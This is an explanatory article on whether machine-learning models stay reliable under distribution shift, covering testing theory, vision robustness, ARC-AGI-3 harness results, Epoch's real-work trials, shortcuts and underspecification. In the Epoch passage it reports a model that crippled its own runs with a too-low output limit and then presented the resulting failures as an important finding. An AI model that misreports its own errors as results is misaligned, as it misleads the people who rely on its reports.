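# Transferability: whether machine-learning models stay reliable when conditions change, react or turn adversarial

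## What is transferability, and why is a test score not enough?

Transferability is a machine-learning model's capacity to stay reliable when the cases it is used on differ from those used to build it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a workshop paper, lists it among the reasons people want to understand the models they use. The difference can arise by accident, as when a hospital's mix of patients changes. The model itself can cause it, because people act on its predictions. An opponent can also create it on purpose. A model with an excellent test score may do badly in any of these situations.

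### Training, testing and risk

A predictive model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a guess about something not yet known, such as the probability that a CT scan shows a tumour. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which they collect many past cases with known answers and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its guesses fit those answers. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* explains that developers then automate a decision by feeding the guess into a rule, such as discarding every message whose predicted probability of being spam passes a threshold.

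A model that memorised every training case would fit those cases perfectly but be useless on a new one. So developers shuffle their cases, train the model on one part and hold back the rest as a test. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A benchmark is a shared test of this kind, with a common dataset and scoring rule. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best existing score on a benchmark.

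The trick assumes that cases are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that every case comes from the same source with the same probabilities, and no case influences another. The source of the training cases is called the training distribution, or P, and a test on held-out cases from P is an i.i.d. test. Shuffling makes the training and test parts resemble each other, but it doesn't make either part more like the cases the model will encounter in use.

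The quantity that such a test estimates is the risk. A loss function puts a number on each mistake (in the simplest version, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), and the risk of a model f is its average loss over everything the distribution could produce:

R(f; P) = E[loss(f(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from P

Here x is the input, y the true answer and E the expected value. Developers can't observe the risk R directly, so they estimate it by averaging the loss over n test cases. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works out how accurate this estimate is. With the simple 0-or-1 loss, its standard deviation is √(R(1 − R)/n), which is never more than √(0.25/n). About 2,500 test cases therefore bring the standard deviation down to one percentage point, and about 10,000 give 95% confidence that the measured error is within one point of the true error. The 10,000 figure relies on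 a large-sample approximation; a one-sided guarantee that holds for any sample size requires roughly 15,000 cases. A large part of the method's appeal is that it requires no knowledge of how the model works.

The calculation above does, however, require P. Let Q be the deployment distribution, the distribution of cases the model is used on. The people who depend on the model bear the risk R(f; Q), which the calculation does not limit. For example, suppose a model that detects pedestrians errs on 2% of daytime images and 30% of night images, and that 95% of images drawn from P show daytime. Its risk under P is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. If a company uses the same model half the time at night, the risk is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%. The 3.4% was a good estimate of the risk under P, and a test set ten times as large would only have made that estimate more precise.

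*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a worse case that really happened. A start-up wasted a significant sum developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used students on a university campus as the healthy group. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, even on an i.i.d. test. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and alcohol consumption, and those differences would not help a doctor tell which older men had the disease.

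One response is to make the conditions of use part of the claim. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with automated driving. Engineers evaluate a vehicle within an "operational design domain" of particular places, roads, weather and traffic, and anyone who wants to claim more needs further evidence. On this view, "97% accurate" is incomplete without saying for whom and where. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) defines the gap for medical language models as deployment performance minus benchmark performance, and divides it among the benchmark's assumptions. The shares are rough because they can depend on the order in which the assumptions are relaxed. They are meant to rank the assumptions so that evaluators can check the most important ones before deployment.

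For the largest current models, even R(f; P) has become hard to measure. An i.i.d. test needs fresh cases, but Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, points out that a model trained on much of the internet may have seen the sources of the test questions, even if its developer was careful. He proves that an evaluator who sees only the model's outputs on cases that may not be fresh can trust the result essentially only when a small number of distinct cases makes up most of the distribution. Many distributions don't meet this condition, though a transit agency's chatbot might, since its users keep asking what a monthly pass costs.

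Direct evidence also shows that general-purpose AI models can score well on tests and still behave unreliably, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an "evaluation gap". In one experiment it describes, researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

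### How a distribution can shift

Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift, and an input unlike anything P would produce is out-of-distribution. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes and which part stays the same. Below, p(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and p(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer.

- In *covariate shift* the inputs change, so p(x) moves, but p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model built on daytime images and used at night.
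- In *label shift*, also known as prior probability shift, the outcomes become more or less frequent, so p(y) moves, but p(x | y) stays the same. A disease spreads while its symptoms remain what they were, to take an example from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).
- In *concept shift* the relation between input and answer, p(y | x), changes. The same article can be local news to a newspaper in one city and world news to a newspaper in another.

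The sorting matters because whatever stays put is what a developer can build on. Under covariate shift, old labelled cases can stand in for new ones if each counts in proportion to how much more common its input has become:

R(f; Q) = E[(q(x)/p(x)) · loss(f(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from P

The formula fails wherever p(x) is zero and q(x) is not. For example, if the collection contains no night images, reweighting the daytime images can't make up for their absence. Label shift allows a similar correction with q(y)/p(y), which is usually easier to estimate because a problem may have only a handful of possible answers but millions of possible images. Concept shift is much harder to correct. The developer usually has to collect new answers and retrain the model if the shift is abrupt, though regular updates on recent data may be enough if it is slow.

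Every claim that a model will transfer depends on an assumption, stated or not, about what will stay the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example in which the pictures don't change but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Someone who sees only the new pictures can't detect the swap, so without an assumption about the labels they can't know whether the model still works.

In practice, it is often unclear which shift has occurred, or whether one has. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used sepsis-detection model because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives a change in the mix of patients as a possible cause. It adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources, and many patients were in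 fact very ill that spring.

### Lipton's account

Lipton begins his passage on transferability with the random split of data into training and test sets. People, he writes, have "a far richer capacity to generalize" and carry learned skills into unfamiliar situations. He cites no experiment for this and treats it as common knowledge, which it more or less was in 2016. He objects that people already use models in situations that require this capacity.

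Sometimes the environment drifts. An online shop adds products and its customers' tastes change, so a recommender trained on last year's purchases slowly goes out of date. Sometimes using the model changes the environment. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk because they had received more aggressive treatment. Doctors relying on the model might then withhold that treatment. The environment can also be adversarial. Borrowers raise their credit scores without becoming better able to repay, and attackers make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The network still did well on its i.i.d. test, so this is not overfitting in the classical sense, as Lipton points out. Classical overfitting means that a model does well on training data but poorly on held-out data.

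These distinctions concern the cause of a shift, while the statistical ones concern its form, and the two classifications do not match one to one. An attacker who slightly alters a picture of a cat produces an extreme covariate shift, because the picture still shows a cat. Withholding treatment from asthma patients changes how likely a patient with given features is to die, which is concept shift. The cause matters because it affects whether developers can test a model on the deployment distribution in advance. A hospital that plans to import a model from another city can first test it on its own patients. But when the deployment distribution arises only once people respond to the model, nobody can sample it beforehand, so even careful developers have to reason about cases that do not exist yet.

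The word has two other established uses in machine learning, and searches for "transferability" mostly turn those up. In transfer learning, a developer takes a model built for one task and reuses it for another, generally with some further training. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines transferability as a measure of how effectively knowledge from a source task can be reused in a new one. This sense concerns which model makes the best starting point for new work, whereas Lipton's concerns whether a finished model will hold up. In security research, an attack "transfers" when an input designed to fool one model also fools another, so greater transferability is worse for the defender. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one possible reason attacks transfer, which is that separately developed models seem to process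 information in similar ways and so may share vulnerabilities.

### From test scores to explanations

Lipton discusses transferability in a paper about interpretability because it is one of the reasons people want interpretable models. He argues that the demand for interpretability arises when test performance doesn't capture everything that matters in deployment. Anyone can compute the common performance measures for any supervised model from its predictions and the true answers. If people also ask for an interpretation, they must care about something those measures leave out. An employer, for instance, wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write ethics and legality as a function to optimise. Lipton finds four other such motives in the literature: trust, the discovery of causes, useful information for human decision-makers, and fair and ethical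 decisions.

Transferability is a slightly odd member of that list because people can often say what they want, which they struggle to do with fairness. They want a low R(f; Q), with the same loss function as before, but they lack cases from Q. With enough of those cases, they could run an ordinary test and would need no explanation to learn how well the model does. The argument for explanations is therefore strongest where cases from Q are scarce or do not yet exist.

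An explanation here means information about what a model relies on. There are two ways to get one, and the first is to use a transparent model and read it. According to Lipton, people may call a model transparent because a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, because each part has a plain meaning, or because the training procedure has provable behaviour. A short decision tree with branches such as "blood pressure over 150" meets the first two criteria. But a model's type alone is a poor guide to its transparency. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, can have so many features that a compact neural network is easier to follow. Its weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

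The other route, post-hoc explanation, leaves the model opaque and analyses it after training. An analyst can compute a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image where changes would most affect the output, or fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one on inputs close to a single case. A system can also show the past cases that the model treats as most similar, or attach a verbal justification written by a second model. Developers like this route because it does not reduce the model's accuracy. However, the explanation is separate from the mechanism that produces the output. A saliency map may look very different after a change to one pixel, and a second model that has learned to imitate human justifications can produce plausible ones that do not describe the first model's decisions. Lipton warned that developers might, deliberately or not, optimise for explanations that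 placate people. The concern remains for today's general-purpose models, for which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that interpretability techniques still need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

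## Do people still generalise better than machines?

Lipton's assumption that people apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations far better than machines do was safe in 2016, but it is now partly out of date. The best vision models recognise objects in badly distorted photographs as accurately as the best human observers, and in September 2026 a language model learned unfamiliar computer games in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. But models still make different mistakes from people, and they do worse than good employees on open-ended professional work. "Generalise" covers all of these abilities, and progress on them has been uneven.

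### Recognising distorted pictures

Laboratory work on vision once firmly supported the idea that people generalise better than machines. In studies from about 2018 to 2021, researchers blurred photographs or added noise to them, then compared how well people and neural networks could name the objects shown. People generally did better. One widely used test, ImageNet-C (2019), applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) recounts that many models that did well on the clean photographs struggled with the corrupted ones.

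ImageNet-C was more or less out-of-distribution by construction. Developers trained their models on clean ImageNet photographs, so a model that coped with blur had generalised to something new. This reasoning stopped holding when developers began training on enormous collections of pictures scraped from the web. One such collection, LAION-400M, contains many blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs, which Li and colleagues found by searching for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related words. A model trained on web pictures might therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it copes with new distortions or because it was trained on similar ones, and the score would be the same in either case. In the notation of the previous section, ImageNet-C used to be a test on Q and is now close to a test on P for these models.

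Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures with matching colours. Another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third shifts slices of it sideways and alters the colours, like a faulty screen. The remaining three cover the photograph with geometric shapes, paste patches of other images over it, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths, from nearly harmless to so severe that either people or a standard vision model can only guess. All of this is covariate shift, because the distortions change the image but not its correct label.

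Li and colleagues estimated how unfamiliar these pictures are to a web-trained model by measuring their Fréchet Inception Distance from LAION. This distance measures how much the statistics of two image collections differ once a neural network has reduced each image to a list of features. It was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also point out that models do much worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity. A distortion can be hard because it is new or because it has removed the information anyone would need.

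The researchers then tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models of the time, on a subset of the pictures. They also tested 19 university students in a dark laboratory. Each student saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, such as bird, boat or chair, with a cash bonus for good performance. Each student completed 600 trials, for a total of 11,400. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, reversing the older result.

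This result is narrower than it may sound. Scores across nine models trained on web data had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on other established tests of this kind. What holds for the best models therefore may not hold for whichever model a company deploys. The students might also have done better with more time. The distortions never changed a picture's correct answer, so the experiment did not test concept shift.

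### Making the same mistakes

Equal accuracy leaves open which pictures each side gets wrong. If a person and a model are both right 80% of the time, they may fail on exactly the same fifth of the pictures or on two fifths that don't overlap at all. Researchers measure this with error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of pictures on which the two observers are either both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, c_exp is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If each is right 80% of the time, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they are both right or both wrong on 84% of the pictures, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means that both fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and negative values mean less than that. Subtracting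 c_exp is necessary because two very accurate observers are both right on most pictures even if their mistakes are unrelated.

A fair comparison also needs pictures of comparable difficulty, and the settings of an image filter don't provide that. Nobody can say how much blur equals how much lost contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore grade each distortion by what it does to people:

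Δ = (mean score on distorted pictures − mean score on clean pictures) / standard deviation on clean pictures

The scores are accuracies on the logit scale, ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A Δ of −2 means human performance has dropped by two of the standard deviations seen on clean pictures. The researchers applied this measure to an existing dataset with 65 combinations of distortion and strength, then used a clustering method to sort the results into four bands: reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD (OOD is short for out-of-distribution). In the extreme band people are only guessing, so there is little point in comparing a model with them.

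In the reference band, models typically beat people on accuracy. Further out, the order depends on the distortion. For example, people often beat the models in this study under heavy blurring, which tempers the headline result from LAION-C. The results for error consistency were more uniform. People's mistakes overlapped more with other people's than with models', and Xu and colleagues describe human agreement as a ceiling that no model approaches. They also used a second measure, which is how often two observers chose the same wrong label for pictures that both got wrong. On that measure, several models came close to the human level when the distortion was mild. Models trained on pictures together with text resembled people most consistently. The human ceiling is based on only four participants per condition.

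A model that fails on different pictures than people do may still be right just as often. Xu and colleagues take this difference in errors as a sign that people share visual features that models use less. Cases that look easy to a person supervising a model may therefore not be easy for the model. If some of the model's own features are shortcuts, they may also predict well on every test so far and then fail in new conditions.

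### Learning an unfamiliar game

Besides familiar tasks such as naming the object in a strange picture, people can pick up tasks they have never met. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tries to measure this ability. It consists of 135 small game-like environments without instructions (ARC Prize, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). At each step, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). There is no stated goal or running reward, so the player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and plan a route to it. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them (ARC Prize, 2026).

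ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of actions a player uses with a human baseline, then combines the results across levels and games. A machine that finds the solution only after thousands of random moves therefore scores badly. A score of 100% means that the player completed every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

To set that baseline, ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They played in 90-minute sessions, had one attempt at each game and got the same information as an AI system would. At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's performance. This made luck too important, because in at least one level an early choice could rule out finishing in the minimum number of moves. ARC Prize then switched to the median player among those who completed the level. It also raised the maximum score for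 a single level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer spoil an otherwise excellent run. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time, but a score near 100% now indicates parity with a typical successful player rather than a very good one.

ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans", which means only that at least two people beat each game. People succeeded in 145 of the 342 recorded human attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of the games solved it, while only two of 14 solved another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

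Even so, models were far behind at first. The best verified score was 0.51% at launch and had reached only 7.8% by July, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Much of the problem turned out to be the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and controls how much of the history it can consult. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could consult its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn.

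OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between actions and old material was summarised instead of deleted, which is known as compaction. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. Zeng and colleagues used a harness called Schema, in which a model writes the mechanics of each game as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% with Schema, without any change to the model itself.

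ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for a later, stronger model under two conditions, the standard harness and a "provider adapter" that preserves reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private games in the table.

| 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Semi-private | Standard | 0.51% | Zeng and colleagues |
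| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% | OpenAI |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Reasoning retained, compaction | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Schema | 95.35% | Zeng and colleagues |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

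Across all reasoning-time settings, Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness. It also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. The baseline leaves out people who never completed a level, so Astra's lead over the typical tester was even larger than its lead over the typical successful player. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with the adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In a separate contest for open-source systems that can run offline, the winning team scored 72.56%.

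Which harness gives the fairer comparison with people? The adapter seems to me — the case for it is simple.

People playing these games remember why they made their last move, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning imposes a handicap that no human tester had. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a uniform basis for comparing companies' models, and believes that a future general intelligence should manage with whatever notes it chooses to keep. It now publishes both scores. But harnesses that let a model write and run code give it tools that the human testers didn't have. Schema also reran low-scoring games and kept the better result, whereas people had a single attempt.

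ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal. None of Lipton's three problems therefore arises in them: the rules don't drift, one player's success doesn't change the next player's game, and no opponent studies the player's habits.

Slay the Spire, a commercial card-based strategy game, requires a long series of decisions with less certain consequences. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had models play it through the ordinary screen interface. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Because the game is nearly ten years old and models have learned a lot about it from their training data,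 Epoch also tested the sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, while top players win about 95%. Its skill evidently doesn't come only from what people have written about the old game. Astra is still well below expert players, though they are a much higher bar than the members of the public who tried ARC-AGI-3.

### Doing open-ended work

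Most professional work, unlike a game, has no winner. To test how models cope with such work, Epoch gave them some of its own. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and one attempt without help.

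Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each satisfying 65% of the items on the checklist that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failed task. Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision. The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Despite having many examples of Epoch's house style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one. But Epoch had already removed one basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try.

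A second round followed in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports an average of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and a score 17 points higher for Claude Fable 5.2. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, so the index would not have predicted the difference. Two Claude models did reach contractor level in analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

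These results are good evidence that high benchmark scores don't carry over fully to ordinary work, but less direct evidence about people in general. Epoch chose its employees for these tasks, and a randomly selected adult would probably do worse than Fable 5.2 on most of them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with the same limitation. Epoch asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never encountered. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved at most 15% of the paper's improvement. However, a published technique is one of the successes of a whole field, and many capable researchers with the same budget would also have achieved little.

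### Sutskever's claim and the argument about data

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, put Lipton's premise more strongly in November 2025. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He cited everyday experience rather than measurements. In his example, a model that does very well on difficult tests fixes a bug a programmer points out but introduces a second. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

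Sutskever suspects that part of the reason is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at set tasks. Companies choose those tasks, and may draw on the benchmarks where they hope to score well. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are an extreme version of the first.

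If he is right, the overlap problem from vision also arises here, except that the models' practice comes from companies rather than from web scraping. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 only partly solve this problem. Developers have had 25 public games to study since the launch, and could train a model on those or on imitations. The model would not have seen the hidden games before but, unlike the human testers, it would be well used to the format.

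The claim was already doubtful as a statement about every kind of generalisation when he made it, since Li and colleagues had published their vision results earlier that year. ARC-AGI-3 seemed to support him in March 2026, when people could beat every game and models scored below 1%. Six months later it no longer did, and the harness experiments suggest that some of the original gap was never due to generalisation. Epoch's work tasks fit his view much better, because they show the disconnect between test scores and practical performance that he was trying to explain, a year later and in much stronger models. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest models still fall well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly because of simple errors.

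The claim that people generalise better rests on an older idea that they form abstractions, which lets them extract a rule from a few examples and apply it wherever it holds. Models, on this view, fit statistics, so they do well where their training data are dense and badly where the data are thin. In Sutskever's version, a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply".

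Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with a strict form of this idea. Astra kept notes on the objects in a game, their positions and the rules, using a compact shorthand that it devised as it played. When it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, extended the program to handle combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. This is abstraction by any ordinary behavioural standard. A defender of the statistical view can reply that Astra learned to build such models from a vast quantity of human code and reasoning. That may well be where the ability came from, but it still carried over to games that Astra had not played.

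The remaining dispute is about how much data people and models need, and a fair comparison is hard even to define. Xu and colleagues point out that people have a lifetime of varied experience rather than a finite training set, so it is unclear what would count as out-of-distribution for them. An adult who recognises a dog through fog or patterned glass may have had years of practice with similar sights. Patel raised the possibility that evolution did some of the learning before a person was born. Sutskever granted that evolution might give people an edge in some respects, but he thinks models need too much text for evolution to explain the difference. ARC-AGI-3 does not settle the matter, because it counts only the moves a player makes in the game, not what the player, human or machine, learned beforehand.

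## Why do accurate models fail when conditions change?

Conditions often change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a hospital buying new scanners or a road crew closing a lane. A model that did well on an i.i.d. test may then fail because its training data favoured the wrong pattern, or because the data were equally consistent with a right pattern and a wrong one.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the conditions that matter. Suppose a developer wants to detect a lung disease using X-rays from one hospital, where half of the patients X-rayed have the disease. Staff there use a portable machine for the sickest patients, and it leaves a mark on the image. Going by the mark gives the right answer 95% of the time at this hospital but only 50% of the time elsewhere, which is no better than chance. Going by a shadow on the lung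 gives the right answer 85% of the time at every hospital.

The cases in an i.i.d. test come from the first hospital, where a model that follows the mark scores about 95% and one that follows the shadow scores about 85%. With 1,000 test cases, the standard deviations of these scores are roughly 0.7 and 1.1 percentage points. The model that follows the mark will therefore almost certainly score higher, and a larger test would make that result even more likely. At any other hospital, the model that follows the shadow scores 35 points higher.

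Giving the model both cues doesn't help. If the cues err independently, then at the first hospital the mark is right and the shadow wrong in 14.25% of cases (0.95 × 0.15), while the reverse happens in only 4.25% (0.05 × 0.85). The most accurate rule there uses the mark whenever the two disagree, so it ignores the shadow. Data from other hospitals would help, because the shadow becomes the better single cue on the pooled data once those hospitals supply more than about 22% of the cases.

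Real medical images also differ between sites for reasons unrelated to disease. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in staining and scanning among the reasons a model can perform worse when it moves to another laboratory.

### Underspecification

If the shadow in this example were also right 95% of the time, the two cues would tie at the first hospital, and the test couldn't separate a model that will transfer from one that won't. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. In a tie, a developer doesn't have to give up test accuracy to get a model that transfers, as they would in the earlier case where the shortcut scored higher, but they need some way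 other than the test to identify that model.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes a search for models that perform equally well in standard tests but differ when conditions change. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data with the same code. They changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. All 50 copies did almost equally well on clean ImageNet photographs. On some distortions in ImageNet-C, their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more than on the clean photographs, and a copy's accuracy on one distortion poorly predicted its accuracy on another. The pattern persisted in a larger model that had first trained on 300 million images.

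The team found similar variation in medical models. Networks that detected eye disease equally well on the usual images differed more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. Skin-condition models had similar overall accuracy but differed in how well they worked for people with particular skin types. Models that predicted kidney injury differed in how much they relied on the patient's physiology and how much on signals from the way the hospital operated.

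Variation between seeds also makes rival methods harder to compare. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that in 86% of papers on medical image classification, the claim to outperform a rival method has a more than 5% chance of being false. That estimate leaves out variation between seeds. In simulations, including it increases the evidence needed to claim that one model is better.

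### Why the data can't choose

Different rules can fit the same data equally well, which is an old problem in philosophy. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a modern version, in which a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel happens to be red. It is then given a photograph in which that pixel is yellow. A rule that gives the correct animal when the pixel is red and the opposite one when it is yellow would have fitted every training photograph, yet nobody expects the yellow pixel to cause trouble.

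Nelson Goodman posed the same riddle in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally.

Aaronson and colleagues answer with sparsity, a preference for rules that depend on few features. The green rule needs only the kind of stone, while the grue rule also needs the date. Their theorem says when such a preference pays off. Each case has n features, and the true rule f uses at most k of them. A developer finds a rule h that also uses at most k features and gets all m training cases right. Let A be the set of features that f or h uses. If the joint distribution of the features in A is the same under P and Q, then with probability at least 1 − δ, h errs on at most a share ε of the cases from Q, provided that

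m ≥ C · ((d + k log n)/ε) · log(1/(δε))

Here C is a constant, and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible rules on k features are. It is the largest number of cases that such rules can label in every possible way.

The proof is short. Neither rule uses anything outside A, so the share of cases on which they disagree depends only on the distribution of A, which has not changed. The error under Q therefore equals the error under P, which a classic result from 1989 bounds. Features outside A can change in any way, even to values that never occurred in training. Adding more of them increases the number of training cases needed only slowly, since going from a thousand features to a million just doubles the k log n term. A second version of the theorem lets P and Q differ somewhat on A. It requires any event with probability of at least ε under Q to have had at least r times that probability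 under P, and the developer then needs roughly 1/r times as many cases.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. The same f must label the cases in both distributions, which excludes concept shift. Another version allows noisy and changing labels, but its guarantee is correspondingly weaker. The developer can see which features h uses but usually doesn't know which ones f uses, and so can't fully check the condition on A. Sparsity alone doesn't rule out shortcuts, since a rule that uses only the mark on the X-ray is as sparse as possible. The theorem doesn't cover that rule at other hospitals, because the mark there no longer goes together with the features that determine the disease.

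Sparsity also depends on how one describes the world. Suppose we replace the feature "kind of stone" with one that gives the kind of stone before 2030 and its opposite afterwards. The grue rule then needs only one feature, while the green rule needs two. Goodman made the equivalent point about language when he argued that people who grew up with "grue" would find "green" contrived.

A learner can't get the right preference among possible functions from past experience alone. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by counting. Suppose an unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0, but 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each possible answer for 0. For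 example, the function that returns the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 fits all three observations and returns 9 for 0. A learner that treats all functions as equally likely therefore does no better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen.

Learning from earlier problems which functions tend to turn up is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies to it. Any method that beats chance therefore starts with a preference that its data did not provide. In practice, this preference comes from things like the network design, the training procedure and the choice of features. Some preferences may still be better than others, since the world may well favour some functions. Ebtekar and colleagues prefer rules that a short program can express using information already available.

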